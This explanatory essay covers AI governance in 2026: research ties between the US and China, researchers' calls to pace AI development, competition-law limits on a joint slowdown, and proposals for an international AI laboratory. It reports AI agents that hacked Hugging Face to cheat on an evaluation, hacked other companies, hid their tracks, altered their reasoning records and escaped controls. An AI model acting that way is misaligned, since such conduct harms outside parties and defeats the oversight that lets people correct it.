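In 2026 NeurIPS is meeting on three continents for the first time, with its main venue in Sydney and smaller ones in Paris and Atlanta. The organisers chose Sydney before the dispute, so it was not a concession to China. The Sydney venue will help some people who cannot get an American visa, but the sanctions rule binds the Californian foundation wherever it holds the meeting. Some researchers suggested moving the foundation abroad. ICML and ICLR, the other two leading conferences, also have American organisers, so researchers who avoided NeurIPS would still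 face American law there.

Chinese officials would prefer more conferences at home. In the two weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. A commentary on the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued that a mature scientific power should help make the rules. No Chinese conference is known to have taken NeurIPS's place. A new one could quickly offer money and official recognition, but NeurIPS's reputation comes from researchers in many countries sending it their best work. A Chinese rival would need foreign researchers to send it their best work too.

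### Limits on people and on models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the American government banned giving foreigners access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. NeurIPS had excluded researchers because of their employers, so a Chinese citizen at an American university could still submit a paper. A restriction based on nationality can affect that person and citizens of friendly countries. It therefore conflicts more plainly with Merton's norm of universalism, although the government was controlling the use of a product, not judging anyone's research.

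American scientists also face scrutiny when they work with Chinese colleagues. The first Trump administration launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage, but the programme ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. In March 2026 a Reuters report in The Standard described investigations of a growing number of scientists at American universities over alleged ties to China. Washington had also imposed sanctions on hundreds of Chinese universities and companies.

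Researchers often avoid more than the rules forbid. Ren Mengye of New York University, NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, said people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", although his own research was public. The NeurIPS Foundation likewise asked authors to check a list that the law did not require it to use.

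China restricts its own researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. In March 2026 China reportedly barred two executives of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's $2 billion sale to Meta. Although that case concerned a sale, it gave other AI staff a reason to hesitate before working with a foreign company.

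### Fewer joint papers

Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration between the United States and China in AI peaked in 2019. Researchers have since been forming two clusters, one centred on each country. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 reported a slowdown at about the same time. The number of US–Chinese AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but grew by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021. The two counts come from different databases, so they may differ on the exact year of the peak.

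Such collaboration is already rare at NeurIPS. Wired found that 141 of 5,290 papers in 2025 had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024, or about 3% each year. A Chinese graduate working at Stanford counts as American in these figures, so they leave out a tie that may matter more.

That tie may weaken too. The Carnegie Endowment found that the United States has kept most of its top Chinese-origin AI researchers, but a larger share of talented researchers now seem to stay in China from the start. The American professor who described the overreaction said his university could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more.

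### Security and contact

The security case for separation is strongest for close collaboration. The Corson panel warned in 1982 that a long visit to a laboratory can transfer more know-how than a paper. A government also has good reason to keep foreign attackers from using a model that finds security flaws.

The case is much weaker for conference papers. Under the first NeurIPS rule, Huawei's engineers could still have read everything the conference published, while American researchers would have lost the chance to read Huawei's papers there. Supporters could reply that sanctions are meant to deny a company the prestige and recruits that a major conference brings, whether or not it learns anything secret. But the United States had not imposed that penalty on Huawei, and the penalty would also have affected the company's co-authors at universities.

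Contact also helps American research. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that Western researchers had invented the neural network design behind today's models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had since changed how others in the industry work. He thought it would be "a massive loss" if the two groups stopped exchanging ideas. But the same exchange helps more laboratories reach the frontier, which was Bostrom's worry about openness, and this can make a later halt harder to arrange.

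A halt would need people on both sides who trust each other's technical judgement. In 1939 the French physicists rejected Szilard's pact partly because nobody they respected had vouched for it. A conference lets American and Chinese researchers get to know one another before they need to agree on anything, and the official dialogue their governments announced in September cannot easily replace it. Compared with a joint laboratory, a public meeting about published work also exposes much less of the know-how that governments want to protect.

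## The 2026 calls by AI researchers to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies believed they might soon automate AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. In July, the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, and Anthropic's agents had hacked three companies.

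Between July and September, scientists at competing AI firms, including some who ran those firms, made four public appeals for ways to manage the danger together. Most of the physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974, by contrast, had worked for universities.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the first of these calls on 14 July, a week before OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public. He was reacting to the American government's June order, which had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight and left the company to negotiate their release with no established procedure. He called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

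Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under a federal agency's supervision. The plan has four parts:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that scores above it counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open. Other models are exempt.
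2. Developers voluntarily share frontier-class models with the body up to 30 days before release. Its experts test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, developers have to pass them before they can release a frontier model in the United States.
4. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the laboratories.

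Hassabis mentioned the slowdown in only part of a sentence and did not explain who would order it, what the laboratories would stop doing or when they could start again. He was more specific about why companies would join. He thought the prestige would attract them, because being tested would mean that a laboratory mattered. He hoped companies would give up a month of secrecy in return for recognition, as the scientists Merton described gave up their findings.

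Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised Hassabis's proposal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Semafor connected Hassabis's call with Plan A, a proposal for an internationally coordinated delay. Hassabis has long wanted an international laboratory for the last steps towards AGI, but this framework starts with one country.

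Its main weakness is that the tests come just before a model's release. A company can use a model internally for months before then, including to build its next model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a body that tested only models nearing release might never have examined them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Two weeks later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

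They wrote that nobody could easily predict how much automated research would speed up AI, but that AI might start improving faster than people could understand or control it. Society might then need more time. But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow all frontier development. They therefore asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

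The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this choice allowed so many people to sign, because someone who considered a slowdown premature could still want to prepare for one. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories might have had their regulators in mind.

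Senior figures at several AI companies signed the letter. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017 while at OpenAI, signed this letter while at his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz found only Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

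Support among ordinary staff is harder to judge. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These headcounts presumably include lawyers and salespeople, so the share among researchers was probably higher. But the letter is better evidence of what the field's leaders thought than of what most people in the field thought. AI researchers in general still disagree about whether AI can rapidly improve itself.

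Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's statement was more cautious than Anthropic's. OpenAI said that development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work.

Some signatories went further than the text they had signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI could keep building better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent not to plan for one. He believed the United States and China could begin without waiting for a global agreement.

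Another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thought that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but that six more months now might determine the outcome because AI agents help safety researchers work much faster. This fits Bostrom's argument that developers can do some safety work only when the system is nearly finished.

The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 stopped the experiments it named, but the 2026 signatories promised nothing about their own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the reason in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but whatever its rivals do, each does better by carrying on, so they all race. The biologists lost very little by waiting seven months, whereas an AI company that waited alone could lose customers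 and staff to a competitor.

The companies were also arguing about openness that month. The Next Web noted that the letter appeared only days after the same laboratories had championed openness. The chipmaker Nvidia had led a separate letter in favour of open-weight models. According to Willison, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning such models but wanted a crackdown on companies that train models on others' outputs on an industrial scale. People can support both openness and a slowdown, although open weights would make a later slowdown harder to arrange.

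### Amodei's three steps

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out a plan for meeting the letter's request. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries around the world to cooperate.

Each step needs agreement from more parties than the one before. A company can let in evaluators without asking anyone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Coordinating the pace requires competitors to agree and may require a change in the law, and global cooperation requires governments to agree.

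ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported the first replies. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk's post, "Dario is right", made no commitment on behalf of xAI.

Embedded evaluators would fill the gap in Hassabis's plan because they could examine models that a company uses only internally. If every laboratory had them, they could also help with a later slowdown by confirming to rivals that each laboratory was keeping an agreement, without revealing its methods. The two pledges do not yet achieve this, since evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot report on what Google or Meta is training.

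### A paper across company lines

On 28 September Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, and his co-authors published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. The co-authors included Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made today's systems possible.

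This was the most traditional of the four appeals, a joint scientific paper by people whose employers compete. Its lead author, Chan, was still free to criticise those employers. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan told journalists the next day that outsiders could not fully rely on the laboratories' own accounts of how safe their models were. Companies often run models internally with important safeguards switched off, so the safety tests they publish may not describe the models as their own staff use them. OpenAI has said it deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked the three companies.

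Chan's co-author Sam Manning said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Investigators then used AI tools to go through the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable". An outside evaluator working inside a laboratory would face the same difficulty, because access to the files is not enough if there are too many for people to read and the tools that read them make mistakes.

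### Pauses that companies chose alone

Several companies independently stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September it disclosed that another agent had escaped its controls, and the company paused training again. Meta delayed its Muse model. Anthropic followed on 30 November with a delay of at least six weeks.

OpenAI paused mostly to make repairs. A company whose agents attack other businesses has selfish reasons to fix the problem whatever its rivals do, so these pauses are weak evidence that laboratories will hold back for the common good. Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by six or seven months, so the United States keeps most of its lead. Anthropic's American competitors are much closer to it, and how they use those six weeks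 will be better evidence of their intentions than their endorsements were.

### The doubters

Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He cited Meta's delay of Muse over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He seemed to think that companies don't need a general agreement if each holds back its own dangerous models. That works for dangers that a company can find in its own model and that would hurt its own business. It does less to reduce the pressure to overlook such dangers when a competitor is about to release something better. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but Zuckerberg did not share the scientists' consensus.

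The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had different doubts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accepted the evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They were less sure how much this would accelerate AI or whether it would be very dangerous, and they were not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, especially if governments did it badly. They also worried that doing nothing could lead to a public backlash and, in turn, to crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.

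They therefore set conditions for any intervention. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should do little harm itself if the danger never arrives. It should not slow the spread of existing AI, put careful laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. If pacing became necessary, governments would set danger thresholds for automated research in advance. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power from its riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of its existing models. Companies would find this easier to accept than leaving those resources idle, although inspectors might struggle to tell risky research from safety research.

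They first recommended that companies publish more about the science of AI, as OpenAI did when it described GPT-3's design in 2020. They thought the leading American and Chinese laboratories already knew most of this science, so publishing it would not change who was ahead, but it would let outside scientists measure how fast research was becoming automated. OpenAI did some of this in November, when it released its perplexity figures.

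Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the signatories had asked for too little. They had written only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed", while experts disagreed on whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was small or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but doubted that a blunter one could have attracted as many important signatures.

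### How competition law limits an agreement

When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter, he said that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States, is meant to stop rival companies from making agreements that harm their customers.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. For others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the old ones. A court could easily see the agreement as a deal to limit output.

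Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s a society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. If they lost in court, their customers could claim three times the harm they suffered, and in serious cases managers can go to prison.

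Antitrust law allows any company to pause on its own, and a rival that notices can do the same, as long as they have not agreed on it. Companies can also publish safety methods and, within limits, write common technical standards. They can lobby together too, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railway companies had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt their trucking competitors. Employees of rival laboratories could therefore safely ask the US government for a way to slow down, even where a direct agreement between their employers might have been illegal.

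*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four ways in which developers could stop work when tests reveal a dangerous ability. The legal risk depends on who makes the decision:

| Version | Why developers pause | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on each developer | Low, if each decides alone |
| Collective agreement | Developers have agreed on the conditions in advance | High |
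| Shared auditor | All have agreed to pause if any one developer's model fails | High, unless the government protects the scheme |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them to run tests and to pause | Low, since they are obeying the law |

The collective agreement and the shared auditor most resemble a scientific community adopting a common rule, and they carry the most legal risk. The biologists of 1974 hardly had to think about that risk, because most of their laboratories had nothing to sell.

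Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle, and in the United States Congress could do so by passing an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved, and in 2020 officials used it to let competing medical suppliers work together during the pandemic. FINRA can set rules for competing brokers because Congress put a federal agency in charge of supervising it. Hassabis's standards body would probably need similar backing before it could coordinate a slowdown without risking antitrust claims. A promise by the Trump administration not to prosecute would be less reliable, because customers and states could still sue, and the European Union has its own competition laws.

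### Washington's answer

The American government adopted part of Hassabis's idea, but not the public institution. According to Semafor, it has asked frontier laboratories to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. The framework would reportedly cover only the top models of American developers.

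Semafor's columnist partly defended the secrecy. He argued that there is little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the tests is to give the government early notice of new hacking abilities. That may justify a security agency in keeping its findings to itself, but a secret test cannot become a common standard, because outside scientists cannot criticise it and foreign laboratories cannot adopt it. The secrecy may also have weakened the Americans' position with Beijing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

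On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The leaders of two of these companies had either not signed the letter or opposed a joint slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main provisions, which are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It gained wide membership partly because it requires little of the companies, and none of these provisions limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

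Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that internal use. Rules like these would not slow development, but a government that later wanted to slow it would know more about what was happening inside the laboratories.

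In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments had discussed AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima later that year that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

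Trump and Xi took up AI again at their summit in Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The announcement did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

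If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power station, a quick explanation through such a channel might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But a warning comes after something has gone wrong, and neither government would learn from it how fast the other was developing its next model.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the dialogue to go further, with the two sides exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human judgement, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting closer coordination against AI's safety risks, so that AI always remains under human control. This official Chinese account contains no commitment by China to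 slow down.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This extends the Lima understanding beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the new understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

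Trump's own position is unclear. On the day he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes him as also rejecting anything that could control or restrain AI. The next day he told reporters in Washington that the technology might be "too super", and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Perhaps he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a private bargain between two leaders. Even so, the plan for joint guardrails was a change from his reluctance in September.

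Chinese commentators noticed the conditions attached. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing has little reason to accept an agreed slowdown if it sees one as a way of keeping China in second place.

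Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing could see the Trump administration fighting internally and didn't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi were expected to meet once more in December, in Miami.

### What the researchers could and could not settle

In less than three months, the researchers made more progress than Szilard had made with the French in 1939. They made it respectable for the head of an AI company to talk about slowing down, and they showed that senior scientists at competing firms could agree in public on what the danger was and what was missing. Two leading companies promised to admit outside evaluators.

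The appeals' effect on governments is less certain. Trump's guardrails came after the scientists' appeals, but also after midterm losses and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director. The losses and outages may have been enough to prompt the guardrails without the appeals.

None of the appeals produced a common rule on how fast to build AI. Szilard and his colleagues in Chicago could not stop the bomb in 1945 because the army owned it, but several of the people who signed in 2026 had authority over their companies' research. Amodei, for example, eventually delayed a model. He and the others still turned to the government because they could not bind Meta, xAI or Chinese laboratories, and they risked breaking the law if they made a pact among themselves.

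The government the researchers turned to has the power they lack. It froze Anthropic's best models overnight in June, and Fortune reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These actions controlled who had access to finished models, but the researchers were worried about how quickly the companies would build the next ones. On that question, the president wanted the United States to stay ahead.

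## CERN and the proposals for an international AI laboratory

The researchers who asked for a slowdown in 2026 could not bind one another's companies to it. Governments could avoid this problem by putting the best researchers in the same laboratory. Europe's particle physicists have shared a laboratory, CERN, near Geneva, since the 1950s. It accelerates particles to very high energies and collides them to study what matter is made of. Some people hope to build the most advanced AI in a similar shared laboratory.

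### How CERN works

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it contributes. Contributions are normally roughly proportional to national income, averaged over three years. The council decides most questions by simple majority, but two-thirds of the members must approve a major new programme, and a new state can join only if every member agrees. A government pays only for the programmes it has chosen to take part in. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

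The council leaves the experiments largely to the scientists. The two biggest collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest machine, are ATLAS and CMS, and each has thousands of scientists from universities around the world. Their institutes build and pay for much of the equipment, choose each collaboration's leaders and review its papers before submitting them to a journal. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS separately found the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. The two teams used different detectors, so each result was a check on the other.

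### Why governments agreed to it

Governments accepted these rules mainly because accelerators had become so expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the cost exceeded what individual scientists, then universities and finally small European countries could afford.

They also risked little, because nobody knew of a weapon that needed particles at such high energies, and the convention lets a government withhold any information it considers sensitive for its security. CERN's *The convention is complete* records that representatives of twelve countries approved the draft unanimously, within their eighteen-month deadline. By contrast, the Baruch Plan, which dealt with uranium and bombs, had failed in 1946.

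CERN's founding countries were also behind the United States, which had the most powerful accelerators. A European government that joined therefore had no lead to give up, and it gained a share in a machine it could not have afforded alone. The countries and companies that lead in AI would be giving up an advantage by joining an international laboratory.

### The break with Russia

CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, but the invasion of Ukraine ended its cooperation with Russia. Russia had been an observer, never a member, and its institutes took part under agreements signed in 1993 and 2019. CERN suspended Russia's observer status after a United Nations resolution condemned the invasion in March 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In December 2023 its council decided to let the agreements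 with Russia and its ally Belarus expire. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia.

Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today. By the end of November 2024, fewer than 350 still had a Russian affiliation (blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024)). CERN continued to work with Russians employed elsewhere and kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Some of CERN's own researchers wanted to condemn Russia, while others hoped that science could keep the two sides talking.

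CERN's member states broke off relations with Russia for political reasons, not because particle physics had become more dangerous. CERN could do this safely because it had few secrets for the Russians to take home. If a country left a laboratory that built frontier AI, its scientists would take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them, and the remaining members would have helped to train a new rival.

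### Hassabis's hope, and why he thinks it failed

Hassabis remembers when only a few dozen people were working on AI properly and "we all knew each other" (Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He has long hoped that researchers would come together again for the final stage. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought he would, and that he had always dreamed of "an international CERN equivalent for AI" where the best minds in the world would take the last steps to human-level AI, and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what it should be for (New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

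He says this has not happened partly for commercial reasons. He told the interviewer Cleo Abram that every major laboratory had a system like ChatGPT by late 2022, but OpenAI released its system first. He had wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for scientific discoveries. After ChatGPT's success, he said, everyone was locked into a "ferocious" commercial race. As in the unilateralist's curse, the company most willing to release its system made the decision for the others.

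He also blames politics. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)). At Davos he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world joined. In April he counted five or six other leading developers, plus the Chinese laboratories (Ahmed's *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (2026)).

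The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, noted that it is easy to support a pause that nobody expects the other companies to accept. Hassabis also says little about his own employer in his account. Google, which competes with OpenAI, bought DeepMind in 2014, so he could not have handed DeepMind's models to an international laboratory without Google's consent.

### Five designs

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" describe very different institutions. The most modest would do only safety research. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and his co-authors suggested such a laboratory in 2023, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. At the other extreme, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development.

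Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States and its allies. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought use Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network, as a model. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to companies but letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them.

| Design | Members | Computing power | Openness | Outside projects |
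|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory | States willing to pay | Enough to study models | Most research | Continue, and lend it their models |
| MAGIC | Every state that signs | One secure site, with a cap everywhere else | Scientific results, after safety checks | Illegal above the cap |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Shared clusters, probably on American soil | Members can use the models, but only licensed bodies may hold the weights | Join in, because the partnership gets the best chips first |
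| Intelsat model | Shareholding states | Joint, with votes roughly in line with investment | Depends on the treaty | Continue, unless a separate agreement stops them |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can buy shares | Belongs to companies, under the host government's rules | What companies choose or have to disclose | Compete, or give way to a favoured company |

Only the safety laboratory could succeed without controlling, owning or outpacing the leading developers. But it would depend on them for access to their newest models, and it might hire away the safety researchers they need.

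### MAGIC

Hausenloy and his co-authors would make it illegal for anyone outside the consortium to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and suggest a cap of 10²⁴ operations. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the cap, so no one outside the consortium could legally train a model with as much computation as GPT-4. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would reach the cap in about a month.

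Governments would enforce the cap through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use. Later they would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty. The cap would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing.

Inside, researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the systems more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, argues that a global cap would let the consortium do this work without being drawn into a race.

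Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree. They imagined the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans first and turning them into a treaty later. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did the same job, whereas the specialised AI that MAGIC would allow, such as systems for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, is a much poorer substitute for a general system.

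### An allied partnership

Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model for frontier AI because AI has obvious military uses. He considers a joint American and Chinese laboratory neither feasible nor desirable. He looks instead to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States ran with several allies and a private contractor. Allies that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

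His partnership might include Britain, some European Union countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with the main AI and chip companies. It would start with one jointly funded model. Members could use it over the internet, or licensed bodies in each country could hold copies of its weights under inspection, much as power stations receive nuclear fuel.

If the pilot worked, the partners would pay for a larger computing cluster and train another model. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips first, or only, to the partnership, and pass them on to other developers a generation later. It would still be legal for companies to train frontier models, but they would lack the hardware.

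Belfield compared this plan with leaving development to companies or to a single government. He ranked the partnership first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and some depend on how much the allies could influence the US government. He expected the United States to make the final decisions, with its partners able only to object or leave.

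The allies would have some leverage, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. In principle they could start a project without the United States. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China, so Belfield doubted that they would risk it.

### Shares in place of a shared laboratory

Intelsat gave its member states votes roughly in proportion to their investment, and paid them a return. American influence was strongest at the start and declined as other countries gained power. This arrangement might suit a leading country better than CERN's rule of one vote per state. But Intelsat did not prevent competition. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own system, Intersputnik, and several other countries launched satellites independently.

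Bostrom goes further towards private ownership. In one version of his scheme, a single American company builds AGI, and foreign governments and citizens, even those of strategic rivals, can buy its shares. Some shares would carry more votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. He hopes that Chinese investors who stood to profit from the company's success would have less reason to race or sabotage it.

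Foreign investors would want protection against the American government seizing the company. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving several countries cryptographic keys. Suppose nine countries each send a regular signal, and the data centres keep running as long as at least four signals arrive. Any six countries could then shut them down by staying silent, but no smaller group could.

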